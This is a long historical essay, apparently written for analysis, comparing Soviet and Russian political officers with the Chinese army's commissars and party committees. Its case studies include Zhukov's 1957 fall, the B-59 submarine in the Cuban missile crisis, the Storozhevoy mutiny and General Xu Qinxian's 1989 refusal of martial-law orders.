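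Colton's reading fits the day-to-day evidence best. O'Grady thought only "a rare junior officer" would actively work against his superior's wishes, and the CIA's account of mutual dependence also supports Colton. Odom's reading is also well supported. Herspring (1999), in *Samuel Huntington and Communist Civil-Military Relations*, found that relations between political and line officers were confrontational in the early 1920s but became more symbiotic as Soviet officers absorbed the regime's values.

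These findings mostly describe ordinary times. A deputy who covers for his commander over missed lectures might still report him for plotting a coup. Kolkowicz could also reply that commanders and deputies got along because commanders had learned what would happen if they did not. A more revealing case is one in which the country's most powerful soldier openly tried to weaken the political officers.

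### Marshal Zhukov in 1957

Georgy Zhukov, the most celebrated Soviet commander of the Second World War, became defence minister in 1955. He was a loyal Communist, but he wanted commanders to run their units without constant interference. He abolished the political officer's post in companies, made ideological study voluntary for officers, and barred political officers from rising above colonel. He also called it "reprehensible" for party members to criticise their commanders at party meetings.

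The party leadership let Zhukov do this for more than two years. In June 1957 he helped save Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, when most of the ruling Presidium tried to depose him. Military aircraft brought Central Committee members to Moscow to vote in Khrushchev's favour. This made Zhukov a valuable ally, but also showed that he could be dangerous to any leader who lost his support. In October, while he was visiting Yugoslavia and Albania, the leadership prepared his dismissal. It removed him as minister when he returned and then expelled him from the party's ruling bodies, accusing him of weakening party control over the army and promoting a cult of himself.

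Kolkowicz's reading explains the accusation well, since Zhukov had reduced the party's presence in the army and senior party officials did object. It explains less well why fellow marshals then denounced him at the Central Committee meeting that expelled him, and why no troops moved to help him. If the army had been a rival institution defending its independence, other commanders should have defended him. Odom's reading would predict both the denunciations and the troops' inaction, though some of the marshals may have acted from fear, ambition or personal dislike.

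The evidence for Colton is more mixed. Political officers in the units did nothing effective to stop the reforms, which suggests that they were a weak control on a minister as popular and powerful as Zhukov. But Aleksei Zheltov, the head of the Main Political Administration, complained about Zhukov to the party leadership that October. So the reporting line did work at the very top, although Zheltov was also protecting his own organisation. A deputy's report could not have removed Zhukov by itself, because Khrushchev also had to want him gone and be able to dismiss him.

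After Zhukov's fall the party restored some of the political officers' influence, which annoyed some commanders, but it did not again require them to countersign commanders' orders. In October 1958 the Central Committee told the navy that success depended on improving political work and strengthening one-man command, according to the CIA's *'One-Man Command' in the New Soviet Party Program* (1961). O'Grady says the party repealed Zhukov's reforms, but companies did not get their political deputies back until January 1967. The leadership evidently thought it could control commanders without a second signature, even though it had just had a scare over its defence minister's loyalty.

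### Submarine B-59

The best-known story of a Soviet political officer and a nuclear weapon comes from the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know about. On 27 October American ships trapped one of them, B-59, north-east of Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The US government had told the Soviet government about this signal. The submarine commanders later said nobody had told them, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that collects declassified documents.

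In the popular version, B-59's captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire the torpedo but needed the agreement of two other officers. The political deputy, Ivan Maslennikov, agreed, but Vasily Arkhipov, a naval officer on board, refused and so prevented a nuclear war. National Geographic's *You and Almost Everyone You Know Owe Your Life to This Man* (2016) describes a rule requiring the consent of all three senior officers, but warns that the exact details are controversial. The National Interest's *How One Russian Submarine During the Cuban Missile Crisis* states that Maslennikov consented. If this version were right, B-59 would be a case of a party representative who could have vetoed the use of a nuclear weapon but approved it.

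#### What the submariners said

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, gave the account that made the story famous. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he says the submarine had almost no battery power left, the engine compartment reached 60°C, and men were fainting. Savitsky could not reach Moscow. After an especially loud explosion, he lost his temper, ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, and shouted that they would sink the Americans even if they died themselves. He then calmed down and decided to surface "after consulting with" Arkhipov and Maslennikov. In this account, Orlov does not mention a vote, a rule requiring three officers to agree, or anyone consenting to fire.

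Arkhipov was the submarine brigade's chief of staff and was travelling on B-59. *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Arkhipov, 1997) places the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it, switched on searchlights and fired their cannon past it. Savitsky, the captain, was temporarily blinded and could not tell what was happening. Arkhipov said that Savitsky might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, after which nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had really been attacking. Once Savitsky could see again, it became clear that they had not. Arkhipov did not mention the nuclear torpedo on B-59, his own part in calming the captain, or Maslennikov. His talk partly rebutted a newspaper article that he thought defamed the Soviet military, so his silence about the torpedo is only weak evidence that nobody wanted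 to use it.

Ryurik Ketov commanded another of the four submarines, B-4, so he did not see what happened on B-59. In a 2012 interview that the National Security Archive (2022) describes, he said Savitsky believed that war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. But in his account, a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov could see that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

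Orlov's story takes place under water, while Ketov's takes place on the surface. Peace News, summarising the historian Serhii Plokhy's use of testimony from two other officers on B-59, suggests that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared in both places. But in its account he reached the control room and gave the second order there, which contradicts Ketov. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky had given the order Orlov described. Ketov was one of those commanders, so he seems to have changed his mind by 2012, or at least to have become more willing to talk.

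Savitsky probably called for the torpedo at some point, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him. It is much less certain that Savitsky was about to fire it.

#### The launch rule

Sources give at least five versions of the rule that governed the torpedoes. In one, from the arms control specialist Michael Krepon's blog post *Vasili Alexandrovich Arkipov* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), the three-man vote was a private agreement among the officers on B-59.

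| Version | Basis | Political officer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons only on the navy chief's order or under armed attack | Battle instructions that Arkhipov quoted | None |
| No arming of the nuclear torpedo without headquarters' permission | A security officer's warning on another submarine, B-130, in Burr and Blanton | None |
| Nuclear torpedo allowed if the Americans attacked and breached the hull | Oral instructions to captains, reported by the National Security Archive | None |
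| Three senior officers on board must agree | Popular accounts such as National Geographic | Usually named as one of the three |
| Three officers on B-59 privately agreed to act only if unanimous | Arms Control Wonk, without a source | One of the three |

The quoted battle instructions cover only conventional weapons, so they do not settle the matter. The submarines' officers described two rules for nuclear weapons. Neither gives a political officer any role, and the two conflict unless Moscow had given the captains permission in advance for one kind of emergency.

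None of the accounts that describe a three-officer rule cites a document for it. The rule would also have been an odd exception to normal practice, because the 1960 service regulations made the commander fully answerable for everything in his unit, as the CIA noted 15 months before the crisis. The Soviet navy could have made such an exception for nuclear torpedoes, much as the United States used a two-person rule. Russian files on the operation, which might show whether it did, remain classified.

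Even less is known about Maslennikov. Orlov testified that Savitsky consulted him before deciding to surface, but did not report what he advised, and neither Arkhipov nor Ketov describes him as taking part. The claim that Maslennikov, the political officer, agreed to fire may have begun as a deduction from the belief that three men had to agree and only Arkhipov refused. That deduction fails if there was no rule requiring all three to agree.

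#### Political officers on the other submarines

American destroyers were also dropping practice charges on the submarine B-130 when Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. Burr and Blanton retell an account by the American naval veteran Peter Huchthausen, in which Shumkov gave the order to impress the political officer. He then told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing the nuclear torpedo "because we would go up with it if we did". The story is second-hand, but it is a plausible example of how a political officer who can report but not veto may still affect a commander's decisions. Shumkov apparently thought the officer would want to see him ready to fight, so he took a dangerous step that he might otherwise have avoided.

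Dubivko, who commanded B-36, recalls in *In The Depths of the Sargasso Sea* that his political deputy, V. G. Saparov, kept up the crew's morale while men fainted from the heat and drank a quarter of a litre of water a day. Dubivko does not present Saparov as a check on the use of weapons.

If anyone restrained Savitsky, it was probably Arkhipov. He was a naval officer of the same rank as the captain, and he served on the brigade staff rather than under Savitsky. In Ketov's version, he also had better information because he was still on the tower watching the American signals. Nobody has shown that he had a formal veto. Savitsky may simply have listened to him as a trusted colleague.

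### The mutiny on the *Storozhevoy*

Political deputies were supposed to detect disloyalty, but in November 1975 Captain Third Rank Valery Sablin, political deputy of the anti-submarine ship *Storozhevoy*, led a mutiny. The ship was in Riga for the anniversary of the October Revolution. On the evening of 8 November, Sablin lured the captain, Anatoly Potulny, below decks and locked him in. While much of the crew watched *Battleship Potemkin*, a film about a naval mutiny against the Tsar, Sablin asked the officers and warrant officers to support him. About half agreed, and he locked up the others.

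Sablin thought the leadership under Leonid Brezhnev had become corrupt and betrayed Lenin's ideas. He planned to sail to Leningrad and broadcast an appeal for a new revolution, but he did not want to overthrow communism. One officer escaped from the ship and raised the alarm, but Sablin took it out to sea that night. Moscow sent ships and aircraft with orders to stop it, and to sink it if necessary. After bombs damaged the ship and disabled its steering, some sailors freed Potulny, who shot Sablin in the leg and retook command. A Soviet court convicted Sablin of treason, and the state executed him in August 1976.

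Sablin's job had given him much of what he needed. He was one of the ship's senior officers and had trained at the Lenin Political-Military Academy. His duties included talking to sailors about politics and showing them films, so he could gather the crew without arousing suspicion. The political officers above him, not Potulny, were responsible for monitoring his loyalty, and they failed to spot the danger in time.

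The mutiny shows that the party could not solve its loyalty problem just by adding a trusted officer, because it could misjudge that officer. But this was one case in almost half a century, so it does not show that political deputies were usually unreliable. The mutiny failed because an officer escaped, pilots obeyed orders to bomb a Soviet ship, and some of the crew changed sides, none of which depended on the political deputy's reports.

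Sablin's case also fits poorly with Odom's reading. Sablin had thoroughly absorbed the party's official values and rebelled because he thought its leaders had abandoned them. Shared beliefs can make officers obedient, but they also give them a standard for condemning their rulers.

### Russia since 2018

Russia dismantled the system after the Soviet Union collapsed, then brought parts of it back. By 2013, according to StrategyPage's *Russian Military Gets More Political Commissars* (2026), the government had ordered ideological training for troops to resume and was using more informants and opinion surveys to monitor their loyalty. In 2018 Vladimir Putin created a new military-political organisation, nominally to improve political education. Its officers belong to a structure within the defence ministry, overseen by Deputy Minister Viktor Goremykin, and no longer serve a Communist Party.

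In an interview for Political Officers Day on 15 May 2026, a holiday Putin created earlier that year, Goremykin said that the organisation's staff had "more than tripled", mainly through new posts in units, especially those fighting in Ukraine. He did not give the original or current number. Eurasia Daily Monitor's analysis of the interview sees the expansion as a sign that Putin worries about the army's loyalty. This is plausible, especially since the organisation now has more staff in fighting units, but a long war is also an ordinary reason to hire people who deal with morale, discipline and soldiers' families.

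The new officers' official duties resemble those of the Soviet political deputy. They lecture, promote discipline and arrange video links between soldiers and their relatives. Goremykin said their main tasks included keeping soldiers highly motivated to carry out all orders. As of mid-2026, they did not have the old commissars' power to overrule commanders, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor, and there was no sign that commanders' orders needed their countersignature.

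Goremykin also said that political officers "frequently assume command" in critical situations. He may have meant that they take over when commanders are killed or wounded, as on Damansky Island, which would be unsurprising in a war with heavy officer losses. It would be a much greater change if they were replacing commanders whom Moscow considered too slow or too cautious. He did not say which he meant, and "frequently" may be an exaggeration, since he was praising his own officers on their holiday.

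## How party committees decide in the Chinese army

Soviet leaders repeatedly changed their minds about whether a political officer should be able to stop a commander's order. The Chinese Communist Party early on adopted a different arrangement, in which a committee of officers makes a unit's important decisions and the commander and commissar carry them out as equals.

### From Gutian to today's regulations

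Advisers from the Communist International, Moscow's organisation of foreign Communist parties, brought political officers to China in the mid-1920s, when the Communists and the Kuomintang were fighting the warlords together. The alliance collapsed in 1927, and the Communists formed their own Red Army, the forerunner of the PLA. Like Trotsky, they had to rely on soldiers they did not trust. According to Li Nan's *The People's Liberation Army as a Party Army* (2022), many of its officers and men came from Kuomintang and warlord forces, so the party put representatives in the units to supervise them.

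Mao Zedong introduced the first party committees at a conference at Sanwan in 1927 to keep up morale and stop retreating units from falling apart, according to *Party on the Bridge* (Quanticle, 2024), a review of Benson and Yang's study of the same name. In December 1929, a conference at Gutian gave the committees a larger role and established the party's "absolute leadership" over the army. The party has kept dual command ever since, except for a short period in the late 1930s, according to *How China commands its 'people's army'* (The Strategist, 2023).

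Two sets of party regulations now govern the system: one on political work, revised in 2003, 2010 and 2021, and one on party building in the military, issued in 2020. Beijing had not published the full text of the 2021 regulations when two Taiwanese colonels, Chen and Zhuang (2021), analysed them in *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」*. Officials explained the 2020 regulations in a question-and-answer, translated by the Washington research institute CSIS, but they mostly summarised the articles instead of quoting them. Outsiders therefore piece the procedure together from older editions and PLA handbooks, and they know the rules much better than they know how closely officers follow them.

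### Committee, commissar and political department

The party committee is the most important of the system's three parts because it makes the decisions. Brigades and larger formations have full committees, battalions have a "grassroots" committee, companies have a party branch, and platoons have a party small group. A brigade's leading officers make up its standing committee, so the people who vote on a plan are largely the people who must carry it out.

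The political commissar and the commander lead the unit jointly under what the PLA calls the dual-head system. They hold the same grade on a 15-step scale that the PLA uses alongside its ten ranks. Sometimes the commander, rather than the commissar, is secretary of the party committee. Allen and colleagues give the examples of air force commander Qiao Qingchen and navy commander Ye Fei, who had both been political officers earlier in their careers.

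The political department is the commissar's staff. It handles party organisation, personnel, political education, public relations and political warfare, which includes propaganda and psychological operations against an enemy. Because a brigade commissar has this staff, he need not depend on the commander's staff to learn what is happening in the brigade. Political officers in battalions and companies have no such department.

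### One decision in a brigade

A hypothetical brigade has orders to cross a river within four days. The commander wants to cross at a narrow stretch, which would mean shelling a village on the far bank. The commissar prefers a wider, emptier stretch upstream because pictures of the ruined village would embarrass the party.

The brigade's committee can decide how to carry out the order to cross, but not whether to cross. The 2020 regulations include the "four obediences", a party rule that requires the individual to obey the organisation, the minority to obey the majority, lower bodies to obey higher ones, and everyone to obey the party's central leadership.

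The brigade's staff officers draw up the plan. Then, according to *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army brief, the party committee reviews it, the political officer approves it on the party's behalf and the commander gives final approval. The commissar oversees the committee's activities as its secretary, so he would presumably put the plan on the agenda, probably after discussing it with the commander. In the navy, Quanticle writes, officers usually discuss so much beforehand that the vote is a formality.

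The standing committee consists of the commander, the commissar and their deputies, as Li explains in a shorter version of his paper. The 2020 regulations replaced fixed numbers of committee members with general principles, so the number may vary between brigades. Suppose this brigade's standing committee has six members: the commander, two deputy commanders, the chief of staff, the commissar and his deputy.

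The committee members discuss the plan as nominal equals and vote. If each sides with their own profession, the commander wins four to two. But his three colleagues may not all support him. In the PLA's ground forces, the commander recommends officers for promotion, and the political officer and the party committee approve them, so a deputy commander has reasons to stay on good terms with both leaders. If two of the three sided with the commissar, the commissar would win four to two. If only one did, the vote would be tied, and none of the accounts cited here explains what would happen next.

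If the commander wins the vote, the commissar has to accept the result and help make the crossing succeed. The commander directs it because he is responsible for military decisions, while the commissar looks after morale, discipline and propaganda. Li writes that both men are accountable for carrying out the committee's decision. It is less clear who answers for a bad decision. If the shelling turns out to be a blunder, the commander can point out that the committee approved it, and so can the other members, who each had one vote in six.

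In this example the villagers got some consideration, which Trotsky's rule of 1918 would not have given them. But they got it only because the commissar thought that harming them would harm the party. If their deaths could have been kept out of the news, he might not have objected.

### Which decisions need a vote

A party committee has to decide all "major issues". The working rules that Li quotes cover all important issues in the unit's "construction", a term that fits training and organisation better than fighting. Lim lists military affairs, political work, personnel readiness and logistics. Becker and Waidelich find in *Sailing Thousands of Miles Without Losing Course* (2026) that the standing committee at the top of the navy directs personnel, training, procurement, logistics, finance, readiness and modernisation.

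On this evidence, a brigade's committee would certainly vote on promotions and the yearly training plan. It would probably also vote on the plan for a deliberate attack, since the US Army brief describes the committee reviewing plans, but presumably not on where a company should dig in for the night. Many decisions fall between these examples, and it is unclear which need a vote. Quanticle notes that there is little public guidance on what counts as a major issue, or on what happens when officers disagree about whether something needs a vote.

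The regulations may be vague because the party wants the committee to lead collectively but also wants individual leaders to take charge of their own areas. Chen's *從中共新修訂「政工條例」*, a Taiwanese study of the 2003 edition, predicted that the contradiction between these aims would become more obvious.

Li also writes that the commissar has the power to "co-sign" orders. This is accurate if it means that the two leaders issue important orders together, but misleading if it suggests a countersignature like those used in the Civil War. Once the PLA committee has voted, both leaders are supposed to treat the result as final, so a commissar who then withheld his signature would be defying the committee he serves as secretary. Wortzel (2024) takes a different view in *The PLA and Mission Command*, writing that today's PLA commissar is "essentially" the same as the early Soviet one, who validated operational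 orders. That comparison leaves out the committee, which can outvote the commissar.

In practice, the commissar may still have a near-veto before the committee meets. The US Army brief describes major decisions as requiring consensus between him and the commander as well as a vote. If both are required, a commander who cannot win over his commissar will often change or drop the plan before the committee has to choose between them.

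### Acting first and reporting later

In times of crisis and war, Li writes, a PLA commander has "authority to command according to circumstances" (*linji zhihuiquan*). He can act without consulting the party committee, but must later report to it on how he used this authority and what he achieved.

According to the US Army brief, either the commander or the political officer has this power. The difference from Li's account could matter if a ship's commissar wants to open fire and its captain does not. Li's account is more likely to be current because it relies on an air force handbook from 2015, while the brief relies on an older Chinese military encyclopedia.

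It is unclear how much of combat the rule covers. Read literally, "times of crisis and war" includes all of it, which would limit the committee to peacetime and planning. Lim and Quanticle describe a narrower exception for emergencies, but neither has found a clear definition of one. The 2020 regulations specify who leads the party organisations of units on combat missions, which suggests that the party expects committees to keep working during a war. The most plausible reading is that the commander may decide alone whatever cannot wait for a meeting.

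The brigade at the river has four days to prepare its crossing, so the plan would go to the committee. If the enemy counter-attacked during the night, the commander would respond on his own authority. The decision would be harder if scouts reported on the second day that the enemy had left part of the bank undefended, perhaps for only a few hours. The brigade would not be in danger, but the opportunity might pass while the committee met. Quanticle raises a similar problem at sea, and doubts that many captains would declare an emergency to fire at a chance target when their own ship was safe.

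The later review could make a commander more cautious, since he may have to justify every shell to his colleagues, or more aggressive, if he expects them to blame him for hesitating. The effect depends on what the party wants from him at the time. Either way, the rules do not require a second person to approve force that a commander has to use within minutes.

### Influence on the commander's career

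Sources disagree about how much say the commissar has in the commander's evaluation. Lim, citing Benson and Yang, writes that he gives input to the commander's superior. According to the US Army brief, he gives no specific input, because commanders rate commanders and political officers rate political officers, but he does report on the commander's loyalty and adherence to party policy. Wortzel attributes the most power to the commissar, writing that he controls promotions and keeps the dossiers on the security and political reliability of everyone in the unit, including the commander.

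These accounts can be reconciled. A commissar may not fill in any part of the commander's evaluation form but still be able to ruin him with a report on his loyalty. Party committees also decide promotions. In the navy, which has no central promotion board, higher committees choose whom to promote using feedback from lower ones, and Quanticle describes the political officer's assessment as a key part of that feedback. A captain therefore has good reason to involve his commissar in decisions even when no rule requires it.

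Command and political careers also overlap. The PLA picks many of its political officers from junior officers in command posts, and they usually have no formal political training when they take their first company-level job. Some officers switch again at senior levels. Lim cites a 2021 analysis of the air force's commissars, which found that five had held senior commands before becoming commissar and three later commanded the air force. Others stay in political work for life. Tian Xiusi, who became the air force's commissar in 2012, had spent his whole career in the army as an enlisted soldier and political officer.

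An officer who has commanded troops can judge a military plan better than most of the commissars of 1918 could. He may also find it harder to see the commander as someone he is supposed to watch, particularly if he hopes to have the commander's job one day.

### Commissars at sea

On a warship, the party committee has five or six members, including the captain, the senior political officer, a deputy political officer and the officers in charge of operations and logistics. The navy has been trying to make its commissars more useful in combat. Commissars must study naval operations and pass exams, which Medill National Security Zone's *Political commissars are a mainstay of the Chinese navy* compares to the captains' exams. Since mid-2018 they have also been able to serve as "mission commanders", a title previously reserved for military commanders.

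Jeff Benson, who co-wrote the CSIS study, thinks foreigners may misjudge who is in charge. He told an audience in 2020 that the commissar's role on warships is little understood. USNI News' *Political Commissars on Chinese Warships Play Crucial Role in Interactions With Foreign Vessels* (2020) reported the study's suggestion that confrontational moves may be a commissar's decision rather than that of a "rogue commander". If so, the second approver would be causing dangerous behaviour rather than preventing it.

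*Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 feature film that the navy co-produced, has a more cautious commissar. The captain of a ship carrying rescued civilians has lost contact with a group of marines ashore and cannot decide whether to wait for them. The commissar takes him aside and reminds him how much the civilians' safety matters politically. The captain moves the ship further out and sends a drone to help the marines.

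The film shows how the navy would like its commissars to behave, and the study's suggestion is only a possibility, so neither is evidence of what commissars usually do. But the two are compatible, because a commissar who urges caution when the party wants civilians brought home safely may well urge boldness when it wants an American destroyer to leave. In both cases he brings the captain's decision closer to the party's priorities.

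Committees could also cause accidents. An American captain who reaches an understanding with a Chinese captain by radio may assume that the Chinese captain has the authority to keep it. As Quanticle points out, the Chinese captain may have to take the agreement to his party committee, which can overrule him, and the Americans may then think he was deceiving them.

### Does shared command weaken the army?

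Critics mostly complain that two leaders and a committee take longer to decide than one commander. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in a summary of their RAND study *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*, conclude that dual command "creates inherent friction that slows decisions". They examine whether the PLA could adopt mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and lets subordinates decide how to reach it. Some PLA researchers favour it because they expect future wars to overwhelm commanders with data.

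Wortzel, a retired US Army colonel, thinks party control is probably too rigid for mission command. He discusses a 2022 article by four PLA officers in *China Military Science*, a leading doctrinal journal. The officers traced the US Army's use of mission command back to 1905 and argued that it had merits, but they supported the argument with quotations from Engels and Mao and ideas from Xi Jinping, China's leader. Wortzel thinks they did this to protect themselves from criticism. If officers need that much protection just to recommend initiative, they may not show much initiative in battle. RAND (2025) makes a broader criticism, that the PLA has always put loyalty ahead of combat readiness.

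Lim replies that few military decisions are urgent, and that the emergency rule covers the urgent ones. Western commanders also consult their staffs before important decisions, and disagreement can expose mistakes. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) disputes the claim that an army so preoccupied with indoctrination must be ineffective.

Commissars may not cause most of the delay. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues also blame the PLA's habit of micromanagement, and much of Wortzel's case is that party leaders do not want subordinates interpreting their orders. A Chinese brigade commander with no commissar might still wait for instructions from above. China has not fought a large war since 1979, so nobody knows how much the committees would slow decisions in one, or how quickly officers would start ignoring them.

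A slow army may also be less tempting to use. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues think that full mission command could make China's leaders more willing to use force, while a half-hearted version could lead some units to exceed their authority in a crisis. If so, the present system makes both somewhat less likely. This would constrain the ruler only weakly and by accident, since it would come from his doubts about the army's performance and not from anyone's power to refuse him. It also may not last, because the PLA is exploring the use of artificial intelligence to speed up its decisions.

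### Li Nan's insiders

The political officers in a unit report to its commanding officers and take "functional guidance" from political officers higher up in the PLA. No civilian party body outside the army has authority over them. The PLA recruits them from its own ranks and sets their grades and pay. A political officer who wants promotion benefits when his unit looks good, so he has an incentive to cooperate with the commander, report successes and cover up failures. Li thinks most critics are therefore seriously mistaken to assume that the commissar is the party's man among the soldiers.

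Li takes the theory from *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) by the economist Anthony Downs, who argued that inspectors are half-hearted unless they have a separate career that rewards them for finding faults. As evidence, Li cites Xi's campaign against corruption in the PLA, in which investigators caught as many political officers as military, logistics or armament officers. He also notes that after 2015 Xi took discipline inspection, criminal investigation and the military courts away from the political officers and had them report directly to him as chairman of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the party body that commands the armed forces.

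The reorganisation is better evidence than the corruption cases, because it suggests that the leadership had also stopped trusting political officers to inspect their colleagues. Li does not give the size of each group of officers, so equal numbers of corruption cases do not imply equal rates. The cases also may not indicate disloyalty, because an officer can take bribes and remain loyal to a leader who allows it.

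Li makes a strong case that commissars are poor auditors, but he does not show that they are useless as a loyalty check. A commissar who hides bad gunnery results helps his own career, but one who hides a plot risks his life, and reporting it could earn him a promotion. Xi kept the commissars after moving the inspectors elsewhere, so he apparently still thought they were useful. The Strategist mentions that disloyalty increased almost immediately when dual command lapsed in the late 1930s, which would count against Li. But it gives no details, and the war with Japan was disrupting every army in China at the time.

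If Li is right, commissars are also unlikely to restrain soldiers who misbehave. When troops loot or start a fight without orders, the commissar shares the commander's interest in hiding it from their superiors. Trotsky complained that Communists in the ranks failed to act against pillage, and Li's argument is one possible explanation.

### Lim's reformed commissar

Lim asks whether Western armies could use an improved version of the system. The United States won battles in Vietnam and the Middle East without achieving its political aims, and he thinks a political officer beside the commander could have tied operations more closely to those aims. Such an officer could also explain to the troops why they were fighting, which commanders have little training to do. The State Department already attaches diplomats to senior American commanders as foreign policy advisers, which is a similar role.

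Lim would depart from the PLA's model by putting political officers only at brigade level and above, where decisions have more political consequences than a company's attack on a hill. They would not police soldiers' opinions. They might rank one step below the commander, senior enough to be heard but still subordinate. He leaves open whether they should be civilians, career specialists or officers who alternate between command and political posts, and suggests testing the idea in exercises first.

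These changes remove most of what defines a commissar. An officer who can advise the commander but cannot outvote or block him is closer to the foreign policy advisers that American forces already have. Those advisers may well deserve more influence, but the case for that does not depend on the Chinese example.

If Lim's officer had a vote, it would matter a great deal whom he represented. Lim argues that an army should be nonpartisan but not apolitical, because it has to carry out the policy of whichever party is in power. But a PLA commissar serves a party that does not expect to lose office. In a democracy, an officer whose job was to keep operations in line with the government's aims would have trouble staying neutral when that government was about to lose an election over an unpopular war.

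Vietnam is also an awkward example for Lim because President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers closely supervised the bombing of North Vietnam and chose many of the targets themselves. The campaign did not fail for lack of political direction, and a political officer who faithfully passed on Johnson's policy would have passed on its mistakes too.

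## When troops were ordered against their own citizens

In May 1989, the PLA's commissars had to pass on the leader's policy. Students demanding political liberalisation had occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and on 17 May Deng Xiaoping, who chaired the CMC, decided to impose martial law. The next day General Xu Qinxian told his superiors that he did not want to take part. The 38th Group Army, an elite formation he commanded that was based about 90 miles from the capital, went to Beijing without him.

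This story was known mostly second-hand until November 2025, when a six-hour video of Xu's secret court-martial appeared online. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* (2025) quotes two Western historians of the protests who saw no reason to doubt the video's authenticity. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the hearing to 17 March 1990.

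The testimony from Xu's court-martial is hard to assess because Xu faced prison and had reasons to play down what he had said, while the generals who gave statements had reasons to show they had been firm with him. The prosecutor read their statements aloud, and Xu could only comment on them. He complained that many had been added later.

### Three days in May

Xu had been in a Beijing hospital with kidney stones since 16 May. He arrived at the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region, the command above his own, at about four in the afternoon on 18 May. The region's commander was at another emergency meeting, so its political commissar, Liu Zhenhua, led the briefing, and a deputy commander explained the details. The 38th was to have 15,000 troops in Beijing by 20 May, with weapons, ammunition and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles.

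Xu first asked practical questions, such as what "other weapons" meant, and learned it meant heavy machine guns. Then he objected. *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a court transcript published by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, contains his account of what he said at the meeting. He argued that the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution. If the leadership had to use force, he said, the police and the paramilitary People's Armed Police should be enough, and if it insisted on using the field army, it should keep the troops in the suburbs as a deterrent. He also said that troops could not tell good people from bad in a crowd. One of the generals present told investigators that the room went silent for about a minute.

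Liu criticised Xu severely and told him he still had to pass on the order. After five o'clock Xu telephoned Wang Fuyi, the 38th's political commissar, on a secure line. He gave Wang the order but said he disagreed with it and would not command the operation himself. According to the indictment, translated in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), Xu rang Liu at seven that evening to say he had passed on the order and wanted to hear no more about it.

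The region then asked Wang to change Xu's mind, and the 38th's deputy political commissar also went to the hospital to try. Xu gave way on 19 May. *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) says that fellow officers persuaded him to lead them and that he issued instructions on how to prepare. None of them knew that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the CMC, had decided the night before to remove Xu from command.

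The 38th tried to enter Beijing on 20 May, but crowds of residents stopped it before it reached the centre. The leadership formally dismissed Xu on 23 May, and the court later sentenced him to five years in prison.

### What Xu admitted and what he denied

| Point | Prosecutors and witnesses | Xu at the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | He refused to lead the troops | The unit should carry out the order, but he personally was unwilling |
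| History's verdict | He warned that the task could make a man "a sinner of history" | Admitted |
| His own post | He said that the CMC could appoint him and also remove him | Admitted in substance |
| Who should decide | The state should issue such an order, and it was wrong to issue it in the party's name | He suggested that the Politburo, State Council and CMC discuss it, and said the legislature could too; he denied the remark about the party |
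| Form of the order | He questioned an order that was not in writing | He said writing would be better because his memory was poor, but that it could follow later |
| Finding a replacement | He told his superiors to find someone else | He did not clearly remember saying so |

The disagreement about the legislature, the National People's Congress, was the most dangerous for Xu. The party commands the PLA, and an officer who said the state should give the army its orders would be challenging that command. Xu admitted raising the Congress because the constitution had brought the armed forces into the state system. Torigian suspects that Xu's version is close to the truth, because he finds it hard to imagine a general with Xu's career denying the party's right to command. He also thinks prosecutors had reason to stress the remark. During the protests, the leadership feared losing control of the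 Congress, and many moderates hoped it would hold an emergency session.

This seems the best reading, but it is a judgement about what a man like Xu would have said. The witnesses' statements agree, but their agreement is weaker evidence than usual because they were all senior officers of the same command, describing the same embarrassing meeting to military prosecutors.

According to the indictment, Xu never again told the regional leaders that he intended to carry out the order. His lawyer told the court that Xu changed his mind on 19 May and said he was willing to take part. Both accounts can be true, because Xu told officers of the 38th that he agreed, not the regional leaders. The indictment's wording is accurate if read narrowly, but it omits this agreement, which was the fact that helped him most.

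Xu denied that he had refused, but when the judge asked what his unwillingness implied, he answered that he personally would not carry out the order. Torigian thinks the case was more ambiguous than the legend suggests, because Xu wavered at the preparatory stage, otherwise kept to military discipline and relented within a day. He had also just left hospital in great pain. This complicates his image as a hero, but his objection was still serious, since he told a roomful of superiors that he would rather lose his command than use it against a crowd.

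### The signature that nobody needed

Several accounts say Xu objected to missing paperwork. China Digital Times' *1989年徐勤先违抗戒严命令案庭审实录* (2025) states in its introduction to the Chinese transcript that major troop movements required the signatures of both Deng and Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary and first vice chairman of the CMC. Zhao opposed martial law, so if such a rule existed and Xu invoked it, Xu was asking for a countersignature that Zhao did not want to give.

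Unlike a commissar's signature in the Red Army of 1918, Zhao's would have been a constraint on the ruler.

There is little evidence that an order needed the signatures of Deng, Zhao and Yang. Torigian traces the story to an internal speech by Liu Yazhou, a well-known PLA commissar. He also found that Yang acknowledged on 24 May 1989 that some people in the military believed in this rule, but Yang's remark does not show that they were right. At his trial, Xu did not claim that the order was invalid. He agreed with his superiors that spoken orders often came first and written ones later. He said the same in private conversations years afterwards, though he also called the lack of a written order a problem.

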